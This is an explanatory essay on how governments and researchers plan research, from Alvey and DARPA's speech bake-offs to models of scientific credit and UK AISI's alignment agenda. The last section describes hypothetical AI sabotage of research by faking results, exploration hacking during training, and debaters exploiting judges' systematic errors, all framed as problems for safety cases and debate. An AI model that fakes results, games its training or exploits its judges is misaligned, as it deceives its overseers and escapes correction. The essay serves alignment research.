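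Brian Oakley, who ran Alvey for its first four years, describes its impact in *Look Back in Alvey* as "apparently less than optimal". He thinks Alvey improved collaboration between industry and universities and trained a pool of skilled people, but argues that paying for research isn't enough to build a high-technology industry. A former director naturally looks for benefits, so his admission of limited impact is more credible than his list of successes.

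Alvey kept its funding and continued past its planned end. *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher, 1987) gave the end date as June 1988, but in December 1988 a minister told Parliament that the programme would continue until 1991–92, with European and new national programmes to follow (Hansard, 1988). Oakley describes a weakness outside the research. Ministers had promised products that British companies would sell around the world, which required customers, capital and managers who wanted to use the results, as well as research.

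### How much of this was planning's fault?

Private investors in the United States also made bad technical bets in the 1980s. Without government direction, they funded companies that sold expert systems and others that made special computers for the programming language Lisp. Most of those companies did badly, so the failures of the government programmes don't show that central planners choose technologies worse than investors do.

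Strategic Computing does point to a problem with plans that depend on several inventions at once. Such plans are very likely to miss their main goal, even if they are managed well. Suppose a project has five parts, each with an independent 80% chance of success. If the parts are useful separately, the planner can expect four successes, but if the final product needs all five, it has only a 33% chance of working. DARPA's odds were probably much worse, since Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of the agency's projects fail.

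The effect of political support is harder to assess. The cuts of 1986 and 1987 hurt Strategic Computing, and Amarel, who then ran its main office, spent much of his time trying to get the money back. But more money might not have produced a working vision system on the computers of 1988. The cuts probably deprived the programme of some useful components and several years of continuity, and mattered less to whether it achieved machine intelligence.

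### Shared tasks with open methods

Strategic Computing also contained a quite different way of coordinating research. From 1988 Charles Wayne managed its speech programme, which consisted of fourteen projects at eleven institutions. Wayne didn't try to fit the projects together into one machine. He had them all tested on the same speech, at annual meetings that a senior DARPA official, Barry Boehm, called "bake-offs". An evaluation of this kind works as follows:

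1. The funder chooses a task, such as transcribing spoken questions about navy ships.
2. It pays for recordings, and people write down exactly what each speaker said. Every team gets most of this material to work with, but the funder holds some back.
3. The funder announces in advance how it will score the results.
4. Each team builds a system by whatever method it likes.
5. All the teams run their systems on the recordings they haven't seen, a neutral body scores the output, and the teams meet to explain what they did.

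The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate. The scorer lines up the system's transcript with the correct one and counts the words the system replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I). The rate is (S + D + I) / N, where N is the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "show all ships near Oslo" and the system writes "show ships near as low", it has left out "all", replaced "Oslo" with "as" and added "low". That makes three errors in five words, or 60%.

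The score forces teams to take their rivals' results into account. If a team relies on hand-written rules about speech sounds and a competitor's statistical system makes half as many errors on the same recordings, the team can't attribute the difference to an easier test. It can keep its rules, but it has to explain why to the funder and to everyone at the meeting. Failures also become visible, which they rarely were in the conference papers Cohen surveyed. Because the funder pays for the recordings once, a small university group can compete without collecting its own.

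The arrangement also spares the funder from having to predict which method will win, which Japan's planners got wrong. DARPA only had to decide that speech recognition was worth having. By autumn 1989, a system called Sphinx could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94% accuracy, in close to real time. Other evaluations tested programs on written language. In the Message Understanding Conferences, which began in 1987, each team's program had to extract the same facts from the same reports, such as who had attacked whom and where.

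A shared task doesn't reward anything that its score leaves out. In 1989 the speech systems still couldn't cope with noise, stress or natural grammar, and a pilot talking to an aircraft in combat would have needed a system that handled all three. A program can also extract the facts about an attack by spotting typical phrases, without being able to answer any other question about the same report. The funder can respond with a harder test. For example, Wayne's next target was spontaneous speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary. But teams then have to wait for someone to choose that test and pay for the data. Meanwhile, an original method that does badly in its first year looks like a mistake, even if it would have outperformed the others after five years.

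Speech research had bake-offs and succeeded, while vision research, part of the same programme, had no comparable contest and failed. The bake-offs may not explain the difference, because speech may have been the easier problem. A recording of a sentence has one correct transcript, while a picture of a road has no single correct description, which also makes it harder to design a fair test for vision. The comparison suggests that shared tasks help when people can agree on what counts as a right answer.

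### Agendas that researchers wrote for governments

Governments have also asked researchers what they should fund. In April 1994 the AAAI held a meeting to help ARPA, as the agency was briefly called again, choose an agenda for basic AI research. *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (Grosz and Davis, 1994) describes how AAAI's fellows and officers, together with a committee of 13, suggested areas that could bring both scientific progress and military benefits within ten years. Attendees debated the suggestions, and the fellows and officers then commented on a draft. Steve Cross, one of the two ARPA observers, had worked on DART, which the report uses as an example of the benefits of AI research.

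Grosz and Davis described four kinds of system that the research might make possible: simulations with realistic artificial people, assistants that find information, software "coaches" that help teams with large design projects, and teams of robots for dangerous or tedious jobs. Seven areas of research, including learning, perception and reasoning, would support these systems. As in Strategic Computing, imagined applications were used to justify the underlying research. But Grosz and Davis expected a system to be useful even with only some of the intended abilities, so failure to develop one wouldn't make the others useless.

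They wrote that limited versions should be possible within five years and that the full versions were "at least one to two decades away". The five-year estimate was about right for finding information, since web search engines were in wide use by 1999. The full information assistant would take requests in ordinary language, work out what a vague request meant, and find materials for a teacher's new course. Chatbots came close to this after 2022, nearly three decades after the report. They can also play Abraham Lincoln for a history student or a Tokyo shopkeeper for someone learning Japanese, two of the report's examples.

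Grosz and Davis had a good idea of what people would want. Their list was less helpful for deciding what to fund first, because it didn't rank the seven areas. Learning was one of them, and a funder couldn't have told from the list that progress in learning would transform most of the others. Grosz and Davis had asked which investments would seem wise in 2019, and by then the answer was fairly clearly neural networks and the computers to train them.

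In 2019 American researchers published another agenda, the Computing Research Association's *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*. It sets dated milestones and also requests large-scale funding. It proposes national research centres, each with at least 100 full-time faculty, 200 AI engineers and 500 students, as well as laboratories devoted to problems such as health care, all funded for several decades. As in 1983, foreign competition was part of the case for funding, and the report lists the billions that Germany, France and China had promised for AI.

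The roadmap's researchers wanted AI systems that could take on open-ended tasks and interact with people naturally, which they thought would require "living laboratories" such as specially equipped homes and hospitals. They also called for an Open Knowledge Network, a huge public database of facts about the world, to support future AI systems. Google already had a private one with about a billion entries.

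Seven years into the roadmap's twenty-year period, anyone with an internet connection can use a system that holds a natural conversation, writes and tests software, and carries out many open-ended tasks on a computer. Companies built these systems mainly by training very large neural networks on text, without equipped homes or a public database of facts. Robots may still need living laboratories, because they have to deal with stairs, pets and patients. For conversation and office work, the roadmap's researchers chose the right goal but misjudged how the field would reach it.

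The government didn't build most of what the roadmap proposed. From 2020 the National Science Foundation funded a series of AI institutes, typically with about $20 million each over five years. One of the proposed centres would have employed 200 engineers, who would cost $20 million in a single year at $100,000 each. The roadmap therefore can't show what a fully funded public plan would have achieved.

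The two agendas got the timing of natural conversation with computers wrong in opposite directions. The 1994 researchers expected it about a decade too early. The 2019 researchers saw it as part of a 20-year effort, but it arrived in about four years. An official relying on either schedule would have needed to revise it halfway through, which is a good reason to include review dates in a plan as well as milestones.

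### State programmes since 2025

The United States has returned to national planning with the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the Department of Energy must connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one research platform. Within 60 days, it must list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges in fields such as nuclear fission and fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and it must review the list every year. These challenges are more like separate problems with shared equipment than like the layers of Strategic Computing, so a failure in fusion research needn't delay work on new drugs. The order supplies no money, and the Mission depends on Congress for funds, as Strategic Computing did.

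China's State Council took a different approach in its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, which mostly sets targets for the use of AI. The targets are for AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Science is one of the policy's six areas for applying AI, along with industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Like DARPA's speech tests, these targets leave the choice of method to researchers and companies. But DARPA's score measured how well a system worked, while the number of users can rise even if the products aren't very good.

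## When does coordination beat independent choice?

The history of government programmes can't show whether planning helps research in general, because nobody knows what the same researchers would have done without a plan. Scientists, philosophers and economists have therefore tried to answer the question by reasoning. The argument began in Britain in the 1930s, and later writers turned parts of it into small mathematical models.

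### Bernal's case for planning

In *The Social Function of Science* (1938), J. D. Bernal, a leading British crystallographer and a Communist, wrote that hunger, slavery, war and much disease continued only because of outdated political and economic systems. He thought other evils, including diseases with unknown causes, needed a serious and well-funded scientific effort, and that denying money to useful research was only one step removed from starving people.

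In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), Bernal complained about how Britain decided which research to support. In a passage quoted in *How Much Does the Scientific Ecosystem Change over Time?* (2025), he described somebody who knows the Prime Minister suggesting that something be done for a branch of research, and said that science carries on in that "typically English way". He also complained that scientists had to publish a great deal to advance their careers, which filled the journals with useless papers.

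In the 1938 essay, he wrote of science, "Not orders, but advice, determine action," and he admired how scientists served a common purpose without losing credit for their own achievements. But he wanted society as a whole to set that purpose. The New York Review of Books pointed out that he assumed only a socialist government with central planning would choose to direct science this way.

A reviewer in The Spectator (1939) agreed with about four-fifths of Bernal's criticisms but thought he had a little too much faith in organisation, since some of the stupidity in science comes from human nature. Bernal's essay also explains why somebody should match research to human needs without explaining how a planner would know which research will meet a need.

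### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

That gap was the main target of Michael Polanyi, a chemist who later became a philosopher. According to Fehér's *Science and Liberalism*, Polanyi visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and was horrified by its attempts to direct research. By 1940 he was arguing with Bernal in print.

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares research to a very large jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish as fast as possible. If each helper gets an equal share of the pieces and works alone, hardly any of the pieces will fit together. If each gets a copy of every piece and works alone, the group won't be much faster than one person. The helpers do best when they work on a single puzzle in sight of one another, because every piece that somebody fits shows the others what to try next. If a director told everyone where to put each piece, the group would work only as fast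 as the director.

In science, published results take the place of the half-finished puzzle. Polanyi compared them to prices in a market, which let people adjust to one another without anybody being in charge. He thought funders should follow scientists' shared opinion and move money towards the fields where the best people are doing the best work. No scientist can judge all of science, but each can judge the fields next to their own, and these overlapping judgements keep standards roughly comparable from astronomy to medicine.

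Polanyi thought a British episode from 1945 proved him right. The committee that funded universities worried that some subjects were being neglected because they were unfashionable, and asked the Royal Society for lists of them. Polanyi objected, but helped compile the list for chemistry, which he found vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent universities a letter singling out seven proposals for new schools of research. One of the chemists' recommendations was a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi was professor of physical chemistry, mentioned it to him.

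He concluded that a central authority can't improve on what scientists do spontaneously. But the episode suggests only that even eminent scientists find it hard to name neglected subjects, and that a letter won't change what universities do. A committee with a budget might have had more effect, good or bad.

The jigsaw comparison also has limits. Fehér points out that it works only if scientific results fit together as neatly as puzzle pieces. Even then, she argues, it shows only that outside direction is unnecessary, and Polanyi needed other comparisons, such as one between science and a living organism, to argue that direction does harm. The helpers can also see the whole puzzle, whereas AI companies keep much of their research private. Finally, it doesn't matter which part of a jigsaw is completed first, but if someone urgently needed the top left corner, it would make sense to assign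 several helpers to it.

Polanyi claimed that independent choice is the most efficient arrangement, provided that each scientist makes the best contribution he can. But scientists also want jobs, prizes and the respect of their colleagues. Later writers asked what happens when scientists choose problems with those rewards in mind.

### How the pursuit of credit divides labour

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) starts with the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Almost every European chemist believed it in 1774, but thirty years later chemists had abandoned it. Kitcher imagines that the evidence very slightly favoured phlogiston until noon on April 23, 1787, when an experiment by its critic Antoine Lavoisier tipped the balance. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all have changed sides that afternoon. But when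 the evidence is so evenly balanced, chemistry would do better if some people worked on each theory.

Ambition can lead researchers to divide themselves between approaches. Suppose ten researchers want to develop a vaccine. A popular approach has a 60% chance of being right and an unpopular one has a 30% chance, but they can't both be right. One researcher is enough to find out whether an approach works. If all ten just want to back the likelier approach, they all choose the popular one, and the world has a 60% chance of getting a vaccine.

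Suppose the people who chose the right approach will share 10 units of credit. If everyone works on the popular approach, each can expect 0.6 units. A researcher who switches to the unpopular one can expect 3, because nobody else would share the credit. Others follow until seven people are working on the popular approach and three on the unpopular one. At that point, nobody can gain by switching. The chance of a vaccine is now 90%, even though all ten chose their approach with their own reputations in mind.

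For independent choice to work, researchers have to agree on the goal, have a fair idea of each approach's chances of success, and know how many colleagues have chosen each one. They have to care about credit as well as truth.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends the priority rule, the custom that credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, even if another team finishes only a week later. He argues that the rule suits cases where a second success adds little to the first, because the rewards then direct people to where they are most useful.

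A modified version of the vaccine example shows why. Suppose that both approaches might work, independently of each other, and that the popular one always finishes first if it works. If society rewarded every success, the unpopular approach would earn a reward 30% of the time, half as often as the popular one. Under the priority rule, it earns a reward only when it works and the popular one fails, which happens 12% of the time (30% of 40%). Pursuing it also raises the chance of getting a vaccine by 12 percentage points, from 60% to 72%. The rule therefore makes the unpopular approach less attractive, but by about the right amount.

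Strevens's argument depends on the first success being real. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) cites a project in which only about 39% of published psychology findings held up when other researchers repeated the work. Scientists at Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in early-stage cancer research and succeeded with 11%. The papers whose results they couldn't repeat had been cited about as often as the rest. When so many first results are wrong, a second team that repeats the experiment does valuable work, but the priority rule gives it very little credit. These rates come from psychology and medicine, so they don't show how reliable AI papers are, but the incentive is the same wherever journals and conferences prefer novelty.

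### Two problems and a few researchers

The pursuit of credit can spread researchers across projects, but it may not spread them out enough. Kleinberg and Oren studied this in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, using a model in which each researcher picks one project. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) describe the model's basic form in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*. Each project has a known value to society, and each researcher has a known chance of solving it that doesn't depend on what others do. Those who solve a project share its value equally as credit, and each researcher chooses the project that brings the most credit on average.

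Suppose one problem is worth 10 and another is worth 6, and each researcher has a 1/2 chance of solving whichever they choose. If *k* researchers work on a problem worth *w*, the chance that all of them fail is (1/2)^*k*, so the problem's expected value to society is *w* × (1 − (1/2)^*k*). On average, each of them gets an equal share of that value. The priority rule would give the same averages if everyone who solves a problem is equally likely to be first.

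A researcher working alone can produce an expected value of 5 on the bigger problem or 3 on the smaller one. Two researchers on the bigger problem can expect to produce 7.5 together, or 3.75 each. Because 3.75 is more than 3, both choose the bigger problem, and society can expect 7.5. If they split up, society could expect 5 + 3 = 8.

This is herding, where more researchers choose the same problem than is best for the field, and it happens here even though neither researcher has made a mistake or is following fashion. When the second researcher joins the bigger problem, she raises the expected total from 5 to 7.5, a gain of 2.5. But she receives 3.75, and the extra 1.25 comes out of her colleague's share. On the smaller problem, she would have both added and received 3. Polanyi's condition fails here because the choice that earns her the most credit isn't the one that contributes the most.

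A third researcher would get 2.92 from sharing the bigger problem with two others and 3 from working on the smaller one, so self-interest now produces the best possible split. A fourth would get 2.92 on the bigger problem but only 2.25 on the smaller one, which already has someone on it, so researchers herd onto the bigger problem again.

| Researchers | Split that self-interest produces (bigger, smaller) | Expected total | Best split | Best expected total | Loss |
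|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 0 | 7.5 | 1, 1 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 10.5 | 2, 1 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 11.75 | 2, 2 | 12 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4, 1 | 12.375 | 3, 2 | 13.25 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 4, 2 | 13.875 | 3, 3 | 14 | 0.125 |

The loss goes up and down as the group grows, because one more researcher may or may not be enough to change which problem someone chooses. A larger field does not necessarily waste more than two researchers do. With very many researchers and only these two problems, the group will almost certainly solve both, and the loss nearly disappears. The example also leaves out the new problems that real fields find as they grow.

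Independent choice can lead to large losses when researchers crowd onto the same problem. Suppose there are ten researchers who always succeed, one problem worth 10, and nine others worth slightly less than 1 each. All ten researchers choose the big problem because an equal share of it is worth 1, so the total is 10. If one of them had solved it alone while the others solved the rest, the total would have been almost 19. Kleinberg and Oren proved that, in this model, self-interested researchers always achieve at least half of the best possible total.

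That guarantee depends on researchers sharing the credit. Carmon and colleagues doubt that they do, since two groups that publish the same result at about the same time may both get cited everywhere. If each got full credit, a researcher would expect 5 from the bigger problem however many others worked on it, and nobody would work on the smaller one. Four researchers would then produce 9.375 for society, when they could have produced 12.

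Their report, written for a university course, also considers how researchers feel about being scooped. If losing a race hurts, people avoid crowded problems, which can make the field more productive. In the two-researcher case, they would choose different problems if the prospect of being scooped lowered each one's payoff by just over 0.75.

### What a funder would have to know

A funder can correct the herding by paying more for the smaller, neglected problem. With two researchers, each gets 3.75 if both stay on the bigger problem. One of them will switch if half the reward for the smaller problem is more than 3.75, so the reward has to be above 7.5. The funder is deliberately paying more than the 6 that the smaller problem is worth to society, but society still gains from the switch.

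Kleinberg and Oren concluded from their model that a research community can become more productive by giving some questions more credit than they deserve, or by giving famous scientists too much credit, though people often complain that both are unfair. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), their main finding is that research communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to make sure that somebody solves them.

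However, the funder can easily get this wrong. If it raises the reward for the smaller problem above about 13.3, both researchers will move there, and the expected total will drop to 4.5, compared with 7.5 if the funder had done nothing. The funder also has to know what the smaller problem is really worth. Splitting up gives society 5 plus half the value of the smaller problem, and staying together gives 7.5, so splitting up is better only if the smaller problem is worth more than 5. If it is worth more than 7.5, the researchers will split up without help, so the funder is useful only if the true value lies between 5 and 7.5. A funder who thinks the smaller problem is worth 6 when it is really worth 4 will encourage a split that reduces the expected total from 7.5 to 7.

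Even a funder with perfect information might not be able to find the best assignment of people to projects. When researchers have different skills, computer scientists know no method of finding it that is always fast, as Carmon and colleagues note. This matters less than the lack of information, since a funder would be happy with a good assignment that wasn't quite the best.

Researchers may also stay away from a problem that needs more of them. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models a race in which everyone who enters has to pay for equipment or training and put other work aside. In one example, three experts could try to decode a set of ancient symbols. Alice is twice as productive as Bob and two and a half times as productive as Carol. Once Alice and Bob have joined, Carol's share of the likely reward no longer justifies the expense and the interruption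 to her other work, so she stays out.

For ancient symbols, it is probably best that she stays out, because her help would take more effort than it was worth. But the group could expect to finish about a fifth sooner if she joined, and if the problem were the cause of a new epidemic, society might gladly consider that worth her effort. Kleinberg and Oren's model doesn't include time, so it can't distinguish these cases.

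### When sharing results makes things worse

Bergstrom and colleagues found that a problem can take longer to solve when scientists can publish partial solutions. Some will do the easy stages, collect the credit and leave, though they would have stayed to the end if only a complete solution had earned credit. This is an exception to Polanyi's view that researchers should see one another's results as soon as possible.

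The philosopher Kevin Zollman described another exception in 2007. In his model, each researcher repeatedly chooses between two methods, uses whichever looks better at the time, and tells certain colleagues the result. Everyone who hears it updates their opinion by the rules of probability. Suppose a standard treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows this yet. In a trial with ten patients, the new treatment will cure four or fewer about one time in six. If every laboratory hears about such a trial at once, they may all return to the standard treatment, and nobody will collect the results that would correct the mistake. If only a few hear about it, the others will keep testing the new treatment for a while and may find out how good it is.

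In Zollman's simulations, communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better method. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed that this benefit appears mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small experiments and little difference between the methods, and that otherwise having fewer connections only delays agreement.

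The model also assumes that nobody will test a method that looks worse just to learn more about it. A funder can change that by paying one laboratory to keep working on the unfashionable method for five years, which preserves a diversity of methods without asking anyone to hide their results. The Canadian programme that supported Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues did much the same for neural networks.

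### Discoveries that nobody could have planned

Most of these models assume that people can estimate the value of a problem before anyone solves it. Polanyi thought this was impossible in basic science. In January 1945, neither he nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of a practical use for Einstein's theory of relativity when asked on a BBC programme. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. If two well-informed people couldn't see the use of relativity forty years after Einstein published it, Einstein could hardly have chosen the problem with that use in mind.

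The AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman extended this argument in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They think that the steps towards an ambitious goal usually don't look like the goal, so people who measure their progress towards it will reject steps they need. For example, the first electronic computers depended on vacuum tubes, whose inventors weren't trying to build a computer. Similarly, the chips that later made deep learning practical were developed for video games.

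Their evidence includes experiments with simulated robots in a maze. A program generated many slightly different robots, kept some, made variations of those, and repeated the process. When it kept the robots that finished closest to the exit, it solved a difficult maze in only 3 of 40 attempts, because the robots got stuck in dead ends that led towards the exit. When it ignored the exit and kept the robots that ended up somewhere new, it succeeded in 39.

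This is a serious objection to any funder who claims to know that one problem is worth 10 and another 6, and it applies even to very good planners. But the maze is enclosed, so a robot that keeps trying new places will eventually find the exit. Research has far more places to explore, and most of them are useless. Researchers who follow only their curiosity also need funding, and whoever provides it must choose whose curiosity to support.

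Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work for modest goals, where people can already see most of the steps. Polanyi made a similar exception for applied research. According to Fehér, he thought society could usefully direct technology, where people keep returning to the same practical purpose by unrelated means, as they did when they made light with the candle, the gas burner and the electric lamp. A lot of AI research is closer to this kind of work than to discovering relativity. Engineers who want to run a model on half the electricity know what success would look like, and a manager can set them the task without foreseeing a new science.

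### Deadlines, shared tools and neglected work

The unpredictability argument is strongest when there is plenty of time. If two researchers both work on the bigger problem this year, they can turn to the smaller one once they have solved it, and society loses only time. That delay matters when the answer is needed by a certain date. A test for whether an AI model can help terrorists make a weapon is most useful before the company releases it. Polanyi accepted that scientists would willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency, but he said little about who would divide up the work.

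Researchers who choose independently may also leave useful shared tools unbuilt. Suppose one of the three researchers in the two-problem example could build a tool, instead of doing their own research, that raises the others' chance of success from 50% to 90%. The other two would then split up, since each could expect 5.4 from working alone on the smaller problem but only 4.95 from sharing the bigger one. The expected total would be 9 + 5.4 = 14.4, compared with 10.5 if all three worked on the problems directly. But the toolmaker would solve neither problem and get no credit, while each of the three could expect at least 3 from ordinary research.

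Toolmakers get some credit, and the people who built ImageNet became well known for it. But there is still little incentive to do work that takes years and that few people notice, such as maintaining software or carefully labelling data. DARPA's speech programme addressed this by paying for recordings that every team could use.

The same reasoning applies to public goods, which benefit everyone a little and nobody in particular. Romero's replications are an example. A funder who pays for them doesn't need to predict a great discovery, because checking important results is useful whether they turn out to be right or wrong. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues more generally that a good division of labour depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand.

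A field has to set priorities when it can't afford everything worth doing. *The Problem of Research Priorities*, an article in *Daedalus*, describes how this happened to American science after federal funding peaked in about 1966. Support for each active university researcher fell by more than half in real terms. Science had previously been so small that hardly anyone noticed its cost. AI researchers can still try small ideas cheaply and without permission, which is how Polanyi thought science should work, but laboratories have to ration their largest training runs.

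## How is an agenda built from questions?

One way to set priorities is to state a goal and work backwards to the questions whose answers would help reach it. An agenda written this way is question-driven. Each question has a stated reason, so a reader who disagrees can say where the reasoning goes wrong.

The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, published a question-driven agenda in May 2025. The team thought alignment research had a coordination problem. What one group should study depends on what the others are doing, but it is hard to see how the pieces depend on one another. Researchers therefore tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and they neglect others that the whole effort needs. The team proposed to write out arguments that an AI system is safe, look for holes in them, and pay specialists to fill the holes. The method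 has seven steps:

1. Fix a goal that is precise enough for someone to tell whether they have reached it.
2. Write down the claims that would have to be true for the goal to be met.
3. Look for evidence for each claim, and mark the places where there isn't any.
4. Turn each gap into a question.
5. Check that somebody could answer the question.
6. Restate it in the terms of a discipline whose members have the right tools.
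7. Revise the list as answers come in or the argument changes.

### From a goal to a list of gaps

UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. Nobody can write a convincing one for an AI system more capable than people, because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. AISI's alignment team therefore writes sketches, which set out the whole argument but leave some of the evidence hypothetical or missing.

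"Safe" is too vague to be a goal, so the team started with honesty. A deceptive system could hide what people need to know to judge it, and many of the ways AI could do great harm involve deception. Honesty is also easier to define than safety, and people can sometimes check it.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI system for its own AI research, on tasks that would take a person one to three working weeks. The system could sabotage the research, for example by faking results, and its work would be too difficult for people to check. As a remedy, they propose debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judges the argument, and the company trains the systems by rewarding the winner. If lies are harder to defend than the truth against an equally clever opponent, the systems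 should learn to be honest.

The company would have to defend four claims:

- The training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers if both sides play it well.
- The system won't become much less accurate once the company puts it to work.
- A small proportion of wrong answers can't cause a disaster in that kind of work.

Buhl and colleagues break each of these into narrower claims until they reach some that evidence could support. They also list "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. They had no evidence in two places and left those boxes blank. One concerns exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies during training so that the training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues treat this as the main way the training could go wrong, but call that "mostly a hunch". The other concerns stability,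 the claim that small errors along the way won't change the result of a debate.

They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. A company couldn't rely on it, but it still helps someone choose a research problem, because it shows how filling each blank would strengthen the rest of the argument.

### One question from gap to final wording

The second claim, that the game rewards correct answers, is hard to defend because people hold debates when nobody can check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues address this by imagining an exhaustive debate, which would follow every argument and counterargument to its end and ask a human to judge each one. Such a debate would take far too much work to hold. But if its verdicts would be true, and a short debate between good players reaches the same verdicts, then people can trust the short debate.

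The exhaustive debate works only if the human judges are good enough. Random mistakes should cancel out over many rounds of training, but systematic ones don't, because the system learns to exploit any bias that earns it rewards. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. Experimenters could test judges on mathematics, where they know the right answers, but people who judge mathematics well may do worse on other subjects. Nor does anyone know how few systematic errors judges would have to make for the debate to work.

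In its list of open problems, UK AISI turned the gap into a question about whether the rules of debate could block the effects of human error even if nobody knows which questions people get wrong. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* made the question more precise by assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε. One debater, Alice, defends a statement and the other, Bob, attacks it. If ε is 1%, Bob may replace the human judges' answers on up to 1% of questions with anything he likes. If Alice still wins, her argument doesn't depend on a few judgements that might be mistaken.

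It is hard to say which questions the 1% error rate refers to. At that rate, people answering a million ordinary questions would get 10,000 wrong. A debater who has learned to win may steer every debate towards those 10,000. Judges who are right 99% of the time in ordinary life could then be wrong in almost every debate.

A reader raised two further objections. The first was that Bob can see the topic before he chooses which answers to replace, and the questions relevant to any one topic may be far fewer than 1% of all questions. He could then replace every answer that matters, and Alice would lose even when she was right. The reader also asked how an experiment could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Someone replied that teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce better answers for comparison. The same person suggested raising ε until the system stopped making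 progress and then lowering it a little, but admitted that this "isn't amazing". It would set the limit by convenience, with no guarantee of safety. The question therefore passed the test of answerability only in part, because a theorist can work out what follows from the assumption, but it may be impossible to find out whether the assumption is true.

The final wording appears in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a set of problems for people who study how humans think. Human judges have biases, limited attention and moral blind spots, and the question is how to design "evaluation pipelines that mitigate these flaws" and reduce systematic error as far as possible, so that developers can safely deploy the resulting models. Researchers are to assume that the AI knows more about the task than the judges do, and that its work has a true quality that somebody could in principle know. Eight smaller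 problems follow, including whether training works better if it gives more weight to confident judges, whether judges should discuss a case before rating it, how long they should think, and whether they ignore help from weaker AI systems or follow it uncritically.

A psychologist can start on any of these without learning the theory of debate. But the safety case depends on whether human error falls below some limit, and the final question is only about how to reduce it. If an experimenter found that pooling three judges' answers halved their errors, the result would be useful, but Buhl and colleagues still couldn't say whether the remaining error was below the limit.

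### Sorting questions so that outsiders can enter

The cognitive science questions come from The Alignment Project, an international fund that UK AISI and its partners launched in 2025 with over £15 million. Its organisers wanted people from many disciplines to work on alignment, so they sorted the questions by discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and told readers to skip to their own subject.

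In an October 2025 talk, Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, estimated that people had put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches, so a newcomer with different tools might see something others had missed. But scientists like well-posed problems, and alignment is full of vague concepts. So he recommended writing problems down in each discipline's own language and saying what each version leaves out. Edmund Lau wrote up the talk as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*.

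UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* is an example of such a translation. Each topic has a summary of the problem, a reason it matters, smaller problems and suggested reading. One of the smaller problems starts from the known economic result that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker might do can sometimes do best by paying a fixed share of what the worker produces. The proof assumes that the worker can't severely harm the employer, such as by sabotage. Nobody should assume that about a powerful AI system, so the task for economists is to find the best arrangement without that assumption. Another problem is what developers should reward an AI system for saying when its forecasts can change what they predict. For example, if a trusted system says that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail.

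Sorting questions by discipline has a drawback when a question belongs to two disciplines. UK AISI wrote that its assumption about human error had to make sense to cognitive scientists and be useful in mathematical proofs. A psychologist who reads only the psychology questions may never learn what kind of number the theorists need.

The list also covers some areas in more detail than others. In UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the organisers say this mostly reflects what they and their collaborators had been studying. The Alignment Project gives as an example the many alignment questions about debate and similar ways of supervising AI. The organisers ask readers not to treat detail as a sign of importance, promise to fill in the other areas later, and welcome proposals on questions that aren't on the list.

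The warning may not be enough. An applicant with a month to write a proposal will find it easier to start from eight specific problems and a reading list than from a single vague paragraph. The areas the organisers already knew best could therefore attract the most proposals, even if nobody thinks they matter most.

### Revising the list

When UK AISI published its agenda, the team acknowledged that many of the problems weren't yet concrete enough to work on, and it planned to add explanations over the following weeks. In the discussion that followed, someone replying for the team said that writing the agenda had made them see exploration hacking as a larger part of the alignment problem than before. They found this encouraging because it might also be a part that people could solve.

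One reader didn't expect debate to work but thought many of the questions would be useful anyway. A good test for any question derived from an argument is whether its answer would still be useful if the argument failed. A theorem about one set of debating rules loses most of its value if people give up on debate, but a better way to detect that a system is holding back in training would help with many other methods.

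A larger revision came in June 2026, when Irving, Jacob Pfau and others from the team joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, to start a non-profit called Resolution. Its founders wrote that they knew of no single approach highly likely to succeed, so they would pursue several at once. They also wanted the people working on different approaches to talk often. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have only a few chances to learn from one another.

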